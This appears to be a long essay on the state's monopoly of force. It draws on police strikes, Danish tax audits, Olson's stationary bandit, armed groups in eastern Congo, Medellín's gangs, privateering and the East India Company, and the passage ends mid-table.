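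Ration coupons may be an exception to this pattern. Before the police disappeared, people who reported losing their coupons normally paid a fine of about the coupons' black-market value. Afterwards nobody could collect fines, and reports of lost coupons rose sixfold. Some of the losses must have been real, since burglaries were common, but many otherwise law-abiding families probably realized they could sell their coupons and ask for more. The authorities solved the problem without force by refusing to issue new coupons until the applicant had paid the fine.

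### Police strikes

Police strikes make for cleaner comparisons because they usually happen in peacetime. In August 1919 nearly half of Liverpool's police were on strike, and looters attacked about 400 shops over several days before soldiers and officers from other cities restored order, according to an official report that Andenaes quotes.

Montreal's police walked out for about 16 hours on 7 October 1969. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), the psychologist Steven Pinker lists six bank robberies, a hundred looted shops, twelve fires and $3 million of damage by the end of the day. Two people died. But one day is too short to say much about ordinary crime, and some of the worst violence came from taxi drivers who used the strike to attack the garage of a limousine company whose airport monopoly they had long resented.

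In February 2017 the Military Police of the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, who do ordinary street patrols, went on strike over pay. The police reported 143 killings in ten days, according to World Politics Review's *Brazil's Police Strike Crisis Highlights Security Reform Failures* (2017). That was more than four times the 2016 average of a little over three a day. Dolzan (2017) reports a police union's count of 149 deaths by 15 February, 85 of them men from the poor outskirts of the state's largest urban area.

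This was an extreme case. Andre Mancha compared killings during military police strikes across Brazil with the average from 2000 to 2020, and found that strikes raised daily homicides by 45%, and by 65% on their second and third days. Most of the extra killing was by gangs that used the strikes to attack one another, not by ordinary people who had lost their fear of prison. In neighbourhoods that rival gangs were fighting over, suspected gang members made up 70% of the dead in the first days of a strike. These figures are weak evidence of how a city without armed gangs would behave.

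### What one more officer does

Police strikes are rare, and a city that loses all its police at once differs in many ways from a city with slightly fewer of them. Economists have therefore tried to measure the effect of each additional officer. Comparing cities with many police to cities with few can make police look useless or even harmful, because cities often hire officers when crime is rising.

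Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, estimated the effect of police on homicide in two ways, using data on 242 large American cities from 1981 to 2018. One method used federal hiring grants, whose timing depended largely on things other than local crime. The other compared two independent counts of each city's officers, because errors in a single count make the effect of police look smaller than it is. The two methods gave similar estimates, with each extra officer preventing 0.06 to 0.1 homicides a year, or one for every 10 to 17 officers hired. In a city of 100,000 people with 400 officers, roughly the average in their sample, hiring 40 more would prevent about two to four killings a year.

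Larger police forces made fewer arrests for serious crimes, so the extra officers seem to have worked mainly by preventing crimes, not by locking up more offenders. For each new officer, they made between 7 and 22 more arrests for minor offences such as drinking and drug possession, which fell disproportionately on Black Americans. These arrests could reduce people's respect for the police, even as the officers save lives in the same neighbourhoods.

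This is good evidence that force matters in an established democracy. It is weaker evidence of how many crimes people would commit with no police at all, because no city in the sample came close to eliminating its police.

### Taxes and information

Doran (2009) argues that neither force (the deterrence model) nor acceptance of the state's authority (the norms model) adequately explains taxpayers' behaviour.

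Suppose the tax office catches an evader with probability p, and she then has to pay the tax plus a fine equal to f times the tax. Evasion pays on average whenever

p(1 + f) < 1

If the fine equals the unpaid tax (f = 1), the tax office would have to catch more than half of all evaders to deter someone who cared only about money. No tax office audits close to half of its taxpayers. If the risk of an audit were the only deterrent, almost everyone would cheat, but in most rich countries they don't.

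*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, a 2011 paper by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, suggests that most taxpayers comply because they can't get away with cheating, rather than because they are honest. The paper reports an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on a sample of about 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them, without warning, and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, threatening some with a certain audit and others with a 50% chance of one.

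The audits found that people failed to declare only about 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had already reported to the tax authority, compared with about 40% of self-reported income, which no third party had reported. Evasion was low overall because third parties reported some 95% of all income. Having self-reported income predicted cheating far better than personal characteristics such as sex, marital status or church membership did. The threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, because people were already declaring almost all of it.

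Third-party reporting makes the probability of detecting tax evasion close to 1 without any extra auditors. A Danish employee who leaves out half her salary knows that her employer has already reported the full figure to the tax authority. To get away with it, she would need her employer to collude, and in a large firm the payroll staff would have to collude too. This is why states care so much about who keeps records. A government that could see cash payments as easily as wages, perhaps with the help of AI surveillance, could probably collect more tax with fewer officials.

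The audits could not find all evasion, particularly of cash income, so the true amount was higher. Even so, many people seem to have declared income they could have hidden at little risk, for some reason other than fear.

People probably obey for both reasons. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a study of tax systems from republican Rome to modern Australia, the political scientist Margaret Levi called this combination quasi-voluntary compliance. Taxpayers choose to pay, but only while they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too. Their compliance is only partly voluntary because the state will force those who refuse. On this account, the main purpose of coercion is to assure willing taxpayers that others are paying their share.

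Forcing a few people to comply can keep many others complying willingly. Suppose that of 100 taxpayers, 10 always pay, 30 cheat unless the state makes them pay, and 60 pay as long as they expect at least 80% of everyone else to. With no enforcement, 70 people would pay at first, but the 60 would then stop because too few others were paying, leaving only 10. If the state can force just 15 of the 30 cheats to pay, 85 people pay and the 60 continue. Forcing 15 people therefore secures payment from 75 who would otherwise end up paying nothing.

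Voluntary compliance gives the state an advantage that enforcement swamping alone would not predict, but it also makes the system fragile. If people think the rich are avoiding their taxes, they may stop paying even though their own risk of an audit hasn't changed.

### Can a state build acceptance on purpose?

If legitimacy reduces the need for force, a weak state has good reason to build it. Robert Blair, Sabrina Karim and Benjamin Morse tested one way to do this in Liberia, where the civil war had left many people with little reason to trust the police (*Establishing the Rule of Law in Weak and War-torn States*, 2019). Over 14 months, the national police sent retrained and better-equipped officers on repeated patrols to randomly chosen rural communities in three counties.

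People in communities that got patrols learned more about the police and the law, and felt more secure in their property, than people in communities that got none. Simple assault and domestic violence fell. Trust in the police, the courts and the government did not increase. People reported more crimes, but the increase came almost entirely from those who fared badly when customary leaders settled disputes. They seem to have gone to the police because the police had become useful to them.

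Six coordinated trials produced a more discouraging result in 2021. Graeme Blair, Jeremy Weinstein, Fotini Christia and colleagues worked with police forces in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda to introduce community policing, which combined foot patrols, public meetings and easier ways to report problems. They surveyed about 18,000 citizens. On average, community policing did not increase citizens' trust in the police, make them more cooperative or reduce crime.

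The researchers suggested several reasons. Senior officers often gave the work little priority, forces moved trained officers to other posts, and the police lacked the resources to act on what people told them. So the trials may be better evidence of how hard it is to change a police force than of whether a changed force would earn trust. That difficulty is still a problem for governments, which would have to work with the same police. Tyler's respondents in Chicago valued being listened to, but people may not feel listened to if nothing happens after a meeting.

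### Which laws depend on force

Survey results and crime figures from police strikes seem to contradict each other largely because they describe different people. A telephone survey mostly describes typical residents, who rarely commit serious crimes under any circumstances. The crime figures during a strike describe the small number of people whom the police had been holding back. A man who would never rob a bank because he thinks it wrong will behave the same whether the police are removed or doubled in number. Andenaes lists three restraints on someone tempted to break the law, any one of which can be enough: his conscience, his fear of what other people will think, and his fear of punishment.

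Which restraint does most of the work varies with the offence.

| Kind of law-breaking | Main restraint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violence by most people | Conscience | Few people turned violent when police vanished |
| Killings between gangs | Chance that police will intervene | Brazilian strikes |
| Theft and robbery | Chance of discovery, for a minority | Copenhagen, 1944 |
| Embezzlement | The culprit is easy to identify | Copenhagen, 1944 |
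| Hiding wages from the tax office | The employer's report | Danish audits |
| Hiding self-reported income | Fear of audits, and belief that others pay | Danish letters, Levi |
| Minor everyday offences | Legitimacy and conscience, with some enforcement | Chicago survey |

The last row is the least certain. Andenaes thought that when nobody enforces laws against things people don't consider wrong, such as parking or price rules, mass violations soon follow. Tyler's results suggest that respect for the authorities can keep people from breaking even these laws, although he collected his data in a city with plenty of police. Both could be right if people respect a rule only while they see it applied to others, as Levi's argument would predict.

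Force and acceptance also depend on each other, because force is of little use without information, much of which has to come from the public. The German authorities in Copenhagen had far more weapons than anyone else in the city but were almost helpless against crime. They kept about 100 Danish detectives locked in police headquarters, hoping to put them to work, but the detectives did little more than answer the telephone and write a few reports. When parts of a woman's body turned up around the city, the German police asked the public for help, but nobody came forward to identify her.

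Trolle's prosecutors had no weapons, but they were careful to keep the public's trust. Before taking on cases against ordinary criminals whom German patrols had arrested, they contacted the Freedom Council, the underground leadership of the resistance, to make sure its newspapers wouldn't attack them. They also refused to use German reports as evidence. They thought any appearance of working with the occupiers would destroy people's confidence in Danish justice.

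Too much visible force can weaken acceptance. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that threats can undermine people's own commitment to rules. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, recommends that a tax authority start with education and persuasion and become more intrusive only with people who don't respond. On this view, most taxpayers will cooperate as long as they know the authority could force them to. This is a sensible compromise, but it assumes that the authority can force those who still refuse, including the biggest taxpayers.

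Andenaes guessed that if the state could no longer enforce the law, only a few people would give in to temptation at first, and others would follow as they saw crimes go unpunished. Copenhagen's experience without police during the Second World War fits this only partly. Thefts jumped at once, then fell from triple to double their old level. Robberies kept increasing through November but had become less common by the spring of 1945, while other crimes and killings were still rising. Residents also expected the war to end soon and the police to return, so they had a reason to behave as if the law still applied to them.

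## How does one armed group become the state, and what happens where none does?

When Copenhagen lost its police in 1944, it still had its courts and criminal code. A medieval valley with three armed families had no police, courts or criminal code. Each family could rob, punish or protect people, and none could stop the others. The two best-known accounts of how one such family became a government both start from robbery.

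### War making as a protection racket

The American sociologist Charles Tilly thought that the founders of European states had a lot in common with gangsters. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he calls war making and state making "quintessential protection rackets with the advantage of legitimacy". He begins a 1982 draft, *Warmaking and Statemaking as Organized Crime*, with the two meanings of "protection". It can mean the safety provided by a sturdy roof or a powerful friend, or it can mean a racket in which a man charges shopkeepers to prevent damage that he would probably do himself. Tilly thought many kings ran rackets of this kind, because they taxed people to pay for defence against enemies whom the kings' own wars had provoked.

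Tilly then explains how the racket grew into a state. A lord sets out to defeat a rival lord, which Tilly calls war making. Armies cost money, so the lord takes it from the people he controls (extraction). Other armed men in his territory resist the taxes or take a cut for themselves, so he defeats or disarms them (state making). He also fights off the enemies of the merchants and landowners who pay him, so that they can pay again next year (protection). Each activity makes the others easier. Disarming his barons, for example, lets him collect more tax, which pays for a bigger army against the next rival. Tilly's examples include the Tudors, who stripped the great English lords of their private armies, and Louis XIII, who pulled down fortresses within France.

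These rulers did not have to want a state to build one. Labaree (2021), in *The State as Organized Crime*, a commentary on the essay, stresses that they were only trying to wage war effectively against strong competitors. By the end, they had built tax offices and courts. Most contenders lost, and Tilly estimated elsewhere that Europe had some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

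Unlike Weber, Tilly uses the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's definition of legitimacy, in which an authority is legitimate to the extent that other authorities are likely to back its decisions. The opinions of the governed matter much less. This may understate their importance, given how much tax depends on willing payers, but the definition helps explain governments that survive mainly because other governments recognise them.

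Tilly was writing about Europe, and he doubted that newer states would follow the same path. Many got their weapons and training from foreign powers, so their rulers never had to bargain with their own people for the means to fight.

### Why a bandit who stays takes less

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) asks why people might prefer one permanent robber to a series of temporary ones. He contrasts "roving bandits", whose uncoordinated theft leaves people with no reason to produce anything, with a "stationary bandit", who monopolises theft in one place and turns it into taxation.

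Suppose a village would harvest 100 sacks of grain a year if nobody took any. For every 1% of the harvest that the villagers expect to lose, they grow one sack less.

| Share the bandit takes | Harvest | Bandit gets | Villagers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

A bandit who plans to stay does best for himself by taking half of what the villagers produce. The villagers would much prefer to lose 10%, but they are far better off than under bandits who take 90%.

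He also has a reason to protect the villagers. If other thieves take a fifth of every harvest, he gets the most by taking 40%. The villagers then expect to lose 60%, so they grow only 40 sacks, of which he gets 16 and they keep 16. If he drives the thieves out, the villagers grow 50 sacks, and he and they get 25 each. Even if he gives guards five sacks a year to keep the thieves away, he is four sacks better off.

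All this depends on how long he expects to last. Say he arrives in autumn, when the villagers have planted without expecting him and 100 sacks of grain are ready to harvest. He could take all 100 and leave. If he takes half and stays, he gets 50 sacks that year and 25 in each later year, so he needs more than three years to do better than by looting. A bandit who expects a rival to chase him out next summer will loot. Olson similarly argues that a dictator who expects a short reign does best to confiscate whatever is worth more than the taxes he could collect on it before he falls.

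In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and points to Stalin and Mao. Both were secure for decades and presided over famines that killed millions of the people they taxed. A ruler's goals therefore matter as well as how long he expects to rule.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

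Few records survive of how the first governments arose, because governments invented official statistics. The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied a place where the process was still going on, the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government has lost control of large areas since the 1990s. For *On the Origins of the State* (2018), he assembled a yearly record, starting in 1995, of what armed groups did in 650 locations there.

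He used two sudden price rises unrelated to local events. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which needed coltan, a mineral mined in the region. Speculation pushed the price from $90 to $590 a kilogram, and the price collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for somewhere safe to put their money. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide from armed men at the mine entrance, whereas a miner can easily conceal a day's gold.

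When coltan became valuable, armed groups settled at the mines, protected them and taxed their output through illegal customs posts. This happened mainly at mines near airports, from which traders could fly the coltan out. When gold became valuable, the groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money. They couldn't see the gold, so they sold work permits to the miners. They also introduced poll taxes and market taxes and set up tax administrations and courts.

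The coltan boom had the opposite effect on the villages that supplied the coltan mines. Armed groups dismantled their existing administrations there, presumably because taxing sacks at the mine was much easier. Rulers tax what they can see, as with wages in Denmark, and build more government when the money is harder to see.

Sánchez de la Sierra also checked whether people gained, using household assets, weddings and migration as signs of welfare. They did where the resident armed group was a local militia or belonged to the Congolese army, many of whose members were running illegal rackets, but not where the group came from outside. The results support Cowen's doubt fairly well, because how a stationary bandit treats people seems to depend on whether he cares about them.

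One militia, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators in September 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It took a census, issued tax tokens modelled on the Belgian colonial system, and charged businesses a 10% turnover tax, a rate it chose to compete with the official one. It punished theft, sexual offences and tax evasion, and had a logo and an anthem. It had about one member for every 16 adults it taxed, compared with one police officer for every 290 or so residents in the EU. Some members were there to fight other armed groups, as soldiers do elsewhere, but ruling this way still takes a lot of people.

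*On the Ends of the State*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, tests Olson's point about time horizons in the same region. It studies what happened when a military operation made it impossible for rebels to go on taxing certain villages. The rebels plundered the people they had previously preferred to tax, so a weak government can make people less safe by attacking rebels without replacing them. Where the government negotiated with rebels instead, the plunder didn't follow, but the deals damaged the government's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

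### Peace among people who keep their weapons

Tilly and Olson describe how one armed group wins, but *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), by the economic historians Douglass North and John Wallis with Barry Weingast, argues that for most of recorded history nobody won outright. Instead, several powerful people with their own armed followers formed a coalition. They kept the peace because each had a privilege that war would ruin, such as control of a port or the sole right to trade in salt. The book calls this arrangement the "natural state".

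Suppose two lords each have a privilege worth 10 a year in peacetime. A war would wreck so much trade that the winner would get only 12 in total, and fighting would cost each lord 2. If they are evenly matched, each can expect 0.5 × 12 − 2 = 4 from fighting, much less than 10, so neither attacks. If one lord grows strong enough to win nine wars in ten, he can expect 8.8 from fighting and still prefers peace. But if his privilege were worth only 5, he would fight.

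This kind of peace therefore requires that privileges roughly match strength, and that the coalition revise them when someone becomes stronger. It also requires excluding most other people from those privileges. If anyone could open a port, the lord's port would be worth little, and he would have little reason to keep the peace. On this theory, a reformer who abolishes monopolies in such a country may start a war. North, Wallis and Weingast think that a country can leave this condition only once the law governs how powerful people treat one another, organisations outlast their founders, and a single political authority controls the military.

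The argument explains why so many poor countries combine peace with blatant favouritism. But it is hard to test, because almost any privilege in a peaceful country can be described afterwards as necessary to keep the peace.

### Votes from paramilitaries

Elections don't necessarily give politicians a reason to disarm everyone else. From the 1980s, Colombian landowners and drug traffickers financed right-wing paramilitary groups, which fought left-wing guerrillas and killed many civilians. In *The Monopoly of Violence* (2013), Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos ask why a democratic government would let such groups survive.

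"The Monopoly of Violence: Evidence from Colombia" argues that a president may leave paramilitaries in place because they can influence elections and care about who wins. In a town of 10,000 voters, for example, he might win 4,000 votes in a free election but 7,000 with the local paramilitaries' help. If he removed them, he would lose 3,000 votes and have to commit soldiers to the task. In a town where he would win 7,000 votes anyway, they would add none. The model therefore predicts that paramilitaries will last longest where they deliver votes to a sympathetic president, particularly in areas where he would otherwise do badly.

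Data from Colombia between 1991 and 2006 broadly fit both predictions. Legislators' roll-call votes also suggested a possible trade. In a presentation of the work, Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2010) describe the paramilitaries as delivering votes and friendly legislators to the president in return for laws and policies they liked, at the expense of public services for everyone else. Colombian courts later convicted dozens of members of Congress for their dealings with paramilitaries, which makes this account easier to believe than correlations alone would.

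A government that tolerates an armed group in this way hasn't delegated force to it, because the paramilitaries were useful partly because they did things no law allowed.

### Living under a gang and a government

In much of Latin America, people live under criminal governance, which means that a gang makes and enforces rules for everyone in its area, including people who have nothing to do with crime. In a 2020 survey of 18 countries, 14% of respondents said that criminal groups where they lived kept order or reduced crime, with national figures ranging from 5% to 26%. From these answers, Uribe, Lessing and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Criminal Governance in Latin America* that 77 to 101 million people live under such rule.

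The estimate is rough and probably too low. Interviewers had trouble getting into some areas with strong gangs, and a more detailed Colombian survey in 2023 found 15% on the closest comparable questions, against 9% for Colombia in 2020. In the 2023 survey, 14% said they had to submit to a criminal group's rules. Some answers may have pushed the estimate up, though, because the question mentioned "your municipality or neighborhood" and people could have been thinking of a gang on the other side of town. Living near a gang that keeps order also isn't the same as having to obey it.

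Uribe and colleagues found that criminal governance tended to be more common in places with more state institutions, contrary to the usual explanation that gangs govern where the state is missing. Brazil, which has fairly strong institutions, had the highest rate, and criminal governance was not more common in poorer countries. Among people who lived alongside criminal groups, those whose groups kept order had more confidence in the government and were less likely to think the police corrupt.

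Some of these gangs are good at suppressing violence. The Primeiro Comando da Capital, which began in Brazil's prisons, helped turn São Paulo from the country's murder capital into one of its safest cities. In their introduction to the essay collection *Criminal Governance in Latin America*, Smilde and Nieto-Matiz think that many recent falls in violence across the region happened because competing criminal networks consolidated, not because of anything governments did. A falling murder rate is therefore poor evidence that a state has regained its monopoly.

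### How Medellín's gangs responded to the police

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, shows in more detail why gangs and governments can grow together. The city is prosperous and well run, yet almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood has a *combo*, a street gang that typically has 15 to 40 salaried members and earns most of its income from selling drugs. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses.

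Many combos break up fights, punish thieves, settle quarrels between neighbours and collect debts. Residents said that combos were easier to contact than the state and quicker to respond, and in 31% of neighbourhoods they said that the combo dealt with trouble more often than the state did. Combos typically charged households about $1 a week and businesses about $2. Only 27% of businesses thought these fees were too high, while 54% thought the city's taxes were. About half of respondents expected threats or violence if they refused to pay, but only 46% agreed that the neighbourhood would be better off without its combo.

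Several gang leaders said they govern because it protects their drug business. The police have no reason to visit a quiet street, and residents who feel well treated don't inform on the gang. This reasoning implies that gangs govern more where the police are closer.

Blattman and colleagues tested this using a 1987 change to Medellín's district borders. The council split the city's 6 districts into 16, and each street block then had to rely on the police station and municipal offices inside its own district. Some blocks ended up much further from these than near neighbours across the new border. Over the following decades the city greatly increased its police force and security spending, and the closer blocks got more of the increase. In 2019 residents of blocks 400 metres closer to the police and municipal offices reported about 23% more governing by the local gang. They also reported about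 11% more governing by the state, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The increase in gang governing was largest near places suited to profitable drug markets and almost absent far from them.

Their model explains the pattern with two opposing forces. A gang governs more as the state comes closer if

λπ > γ

where π is what the gang could earn from fully controlling the block, mostly from drugs, and γ measures how readily residents would swap the gang's protection for the state's. λ measures how much a stronger state presence adds to the gang's reward for governing a little more. If γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, gangs with more than 5 at stake respond to the state by governing more, and those with less at stake retreat. λ comes from a contest success function, and in the simplest version it is positive only where the gang already governs more than the state does. A large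 enough increase in state presence could therefore still drive the gang out, and combos do little governing in Medellín's rich neighbourhoods, where the state has long been strong.

One weakness of the study is that nobody recorded which blocks had gangs before 1987, so Blattman and colleagues assume that the council didn't draw the borders around existing gangs. Another is that it offers little support for the leaders' belief that governing wins loyalty, because people near drug markets thought less of the combo the more it governed. The evidence fits better with the explanation that order keeps the police away, though the researchers couldn't test it directly.

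The same researchers got a very different result from a randomised trial in the city. *State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 20 months from early 2018, the city increased the attention its civilian staff gave to 40 small areas, chosen from 80, at least tenfold. On average, residents barely noticed, and the combos showed no sign of reacting. Interviews suggest that gang members worry about police, not municipal staff. In areas where the state was relatively strong at the start, its legitimacy rose by about 10%, and reports of fights and public disorder fell by 40%. In areas where gangs were stronger at the start, nothing improved, apparently because officials there were less likely to keep their promises.

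That last finding comes from splitting one modest sample in two, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, politicians who want quick results have a reason to invest where the state is already strong, and the gaps in its control will persist even as the city gets richer overall.

### What such a state still has

The governments of Colombia and the Congo remain the only bodies that can pass laws, issue passports or sign treaties for their territories. In Medellín the city builds the roads and runs the schools, even where a combo, or street gang, settles disputes. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Lessing stresses that the state is never entirely absent from neighbourhoods that gangs govern, and that residents keep a form of citizenship.

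States can keep their recognition abroad even when their governments lose control of much of their territory, as several in Africa had by 1982. That year the political scientists Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg argued that weak African states rarely disappeared because other governments went on treating them as states and respecting their borders. This is legitimacy in Tilly's sense, confirmed here by foreign governments. Somaliland, by contrast, had its own army, police, currency and elections after breaking away from Somalia in 1991, but no member of the United Nations recognised it for more than thirty years.

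So a state can keep its legal claim, its seat at the United Nations and most public services without having superior force everywhere in its territory. For Weber, though, success depends on whether people in the territory accept the claim. In eastern Congo, many people see the armed groups as more legitimate than the government, so the monopoly has failed there in people's beliefs as well as in force. Medellín is a milder case. Residents rated the state 0.58 and the combos 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined trust, fairness and satisfaction, and many seem to think both have some right to intervene.

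### Strength or will?

One could object that most of these governments have plenty of force but don't use it. Uribe and colleagues say that state forces can usually enter gang-governed areas at will, though not always without a fight. The Colombian study seems to support this objection strongly, since a president who gains votes from paramilitaries holds back by choice.

A president may have a much larger army than any paramilitary leader and still never order it to move against the paramilitaries, because they can deliver votes. They could hardly do that as reliably if the state were able to protect voters who defied them. Where the state is too weak locally to keep armed groups out of elections, the politicians who win may therefore have less reason to strengthen it.

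Part of Medellín's problem is that combo members outnumber police officers on duty by roughly twelve to one, according to an estimate by Blattman and colleagues. A police patrol area usually has two officers on a motorbike at any given time. The police can win any particular fight by bringing in specialised units, but they can't do so every day on every corner of a city with some 350 combos. In the randomised trial, the city government had the will but still failed to deliver in the areas that most needed it.

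The best evidence for the objection comes from El Salvador. Starting in March 2022, its government suspended several constitutional rights and jailed more than 80,000 people, well over 1% of the population. Within a couple of years, the gangs that had ruled much of the country lost their hold. The state evidently could overpower them, but it did so by arresting people on thin evidence and holding them for long periods without an ordinary trial. Human rights groups say that many of them had nothing to do with the gangs.

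Will and strength are hard to separate because a state has the enforcement advantage only if it can enforce its rules without too much effort or harm. A government that knows exactly who the gang members are can remove them lawfully and with little effort. One that doesn't know must either leave them alone or lock up many young men in the hope that most are guilty. Many governments that refuse to make such mass arrests will seem unwilling to act.

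## What happened when companies had armies of their own?

Medellín's combos use force without the government's permission, but for several centuries European rulers allowed private fighters to use force as long as they did so abroad. Thomson (1994) tells the history of this practice in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* and points out that theorists of the state have mostly ignored the difference between force used inside a state's territory and force that comes out of it. A king could disarm his barons at home while letting his merchants raise armies in Asia.

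If a company can escape a state by matching it in force, it should have happened in those centuries.

### Licensed robbery at sea

A privateer was a privately owned warship with a government commission to attack enemy shipping in wartime. Its owner and crew kept some or all of what they took. Henry III of England issued the first such commissions in 1243, in return for half the proceeds. A letter of marque was originally a peacetime licence that let a merchant robbed by foreigners take goods of equal value from any ship of the robber's nation. The two practices soon merged.

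Privateers gave rulers a navy they didn't have to pay for. Thomson reports that Francis Drake's plunder of Peru repaid his backers, who included Queen Elizabeth I, 47 times over. Private ventures also let rulers deny responsibility. When James I was deciding whether to let a company settle Virginia, which Spain claimed, his advisers told him that a failure would be "but the attempt of private gentlemen". If the venture succeeded, he could claim a share because the gentlemen were his subjects.

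Only the commission distinguished a privateer from a pirate. Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), a review of Thomson's book, quotes her remark that a subject could hold a commission, lose it and become a pirate a year later, then get an amnesty and a new commission within six months.

Governments delegated this force badly. British privateers in the Seven Years' War sometimes seized ships that British courts had just released. When a privateer attacked a Prussian subject's ship, Frederick the Great seized money that English lenders had lent him and used the interest to compensate the merchants. The British government tightened its rules, but strict rules made privateering less profitable, so fewer people would take the risk. Thomson thinks that in every form of licensed violence, private fighters were most useful when the state controlled them least.

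In her account, governments stopped licensing violence because other governments began to hold them responsible for it. Citizens rarely demanded the change, and many resisted it. Eighteenth-century armies routinely hired foreign mercenaries, for example, but a state whose subjects fought for one side in a war could hardly claim to be neutral. The United States restricted foreign enlistment in the 1790s, Britain did so in 1819, and most other states followed.

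Privateering ended with a bargain among seven powers that met in Paris after the Crimean War. Britain had the most merchant ships to lose, and its navy was large enough to do without privateers, so it wanted a ban. Countries that were usually neutral wanted Britain to stop seizing enemy goods from their ships. The French chairman, Count Walewski, put both demands into one package that a state had to accept or reject as a whole. The text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, is dated 16 April 1856 and binds only the states that accede to it. Within two years, 42 of the 46 invited states had joined.

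The United States refused to accept the ban on privateering because privateers were a weak navy's best weapon. It offered to accept if warships also had to leave private property alone. Five years later the Confederacy commissioned privateers against American ships, and Washington tried to join the declaration, hoping that Britain and France would then have to treat the privateers as pirates, but both countries declined. Neither side used privateers in the Spanish-American War of 1898, although the declaration bound neither of them. The American government revived a version of licensing private attackers in its 2026 programme for private hacking.

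Thomson argues that power didn't decide how states gave up these practices, since both weak and strong states shaped the rules. That seems right for mercenaries, but less so for privateering, which Britain helped to abolish once its own navy could do the job better. She also can't compare what happened with a world in which states kept the old system.

### The East India Company

Privateers were small businesses. The English East India Company, which received its first royal charter in 1600, is a much harder test.

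The Company's merchants needed a charter because without one the Crown could punish them for unlawful assembly, and their association could not sue, enforce contracts or own property. The charter also gave them a monopoly on English trade with Asia. A new charter in 1661 let the Company judge its own people, build forts, and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers.

The East India Company's first soldiers were a handful of guards at its trading posts. In the 1740s the wars between Britain and France spread to India, and the Company's forces grew. In 1757 it overthrew the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, where two of his generals kept their armies out of the battle. In 1764, at Buxar, about 7,000 of its troops beat nearly 40,000 opponents, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The next year the weakened Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect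 taxes in Bengal, India's richest province.

In the first years of the 1800s, the Company's army was probably about as large as the British army, though popular histories often say it was twice the size. Open's *The First Predator* gives the Company 260,000 soldiers by 1803, and the Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders* gives nearly 200,000 but still calls that twice the British total. The encyclopedia entry *Indian Army* gives a lower count of 154,500, made up of 64,000 men in the Bengal army in 1805, 64,000 in the Madras army and 26,500 in the Bombay army. The National Army Museum's figure of 250,000 is for the "early 19th century", so it may describe a later year. The British army had roughly 150,000 regulars around 1805, having grown from about 40,000 men in 1793, and reached about 250,000 in 1813.

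The East India Company sometimes defied the British government. When British forces captured the French port of Pondichéry in 1761, the Company's governor at Madras demanded it as Company property. The army and navy officers refused, so he threatened to stop feeding the king's troops, and the government gave in. In Canada, another chartered company, the Hudson's Bay Company, fired across the bows of two Royal Navy ships that had come to spend the winter at its fort.

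But the Company's wars cost more than its trade could support. In 1767, after an inquiry into its conquests, Parliament made the Company pay £400,000 a year for the right to keep its Indian tax revenue. By 1773 it couldn't pay and had to borrow £1.4 million from the government. Ministers used its weakness to impose conditions, and the state then took control in stages.

| Year | What Parliament did |
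|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the money, capped dividends until the Company repaid it, and named a governor-general and council for Bengal |
| 1784 | Put the Company's civil and military government under a Board of Control of six privy councillors, but left its trade alone |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly, except for tea and trade with China, and declared the Crown sovereign over its territories |
| 1833 | Ended the rest of the monopoly and told the Company to wind up its commerce |
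| 1858 | Transferred its territories, powers and army to the Crown |

After 1784 ministers wrote the orders, and the Company's officials sent them to India in the Company's name. The 1813 declaration of British sovereignty owed a lot to foreign governments, as Thomson's theory predicts. The Company held some places from the Crown, some from Indian princes and some by conquest, and British diplomats found it hard to explain to the French and the Dutch who ruled these places. France and the Netherlands acknowledged British sovereignty in India in 1814.

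In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt came close to ending British rule in northern India. Parliament blamed the Company and finally abolished its government the next year. The Company responded with a petition that the philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of its senior officials, wrote for the directors. Its shareholders had little reason to resist, because the 1833 act had guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes.

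The most serious resistance came from the Company's European soldiers, who objected to being transferred to the Queen's service without being asked. They had no interest in fighting for the Company's independence, and about 10,000 of them took a discharge and went home.

### A test of independence

The Company had an army as large as Britain's and never came close to using it against Britain. It relied on the British state in at least five ways.

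| What it needed | Where it got it | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A charter that came up for renewal about every twenty years | Refuse it or rewrite it |
| Money | Indian taxes and bankers, and Parliament in a crisis | Attach conditions to a rescue |
| Supplies | British guns, ships and recruits, and regiments on loan from the Crown | Withhold them |
| Territory | Offices, docks and warehouses in London, where the directors lived | Seize the property or arrest the directors |
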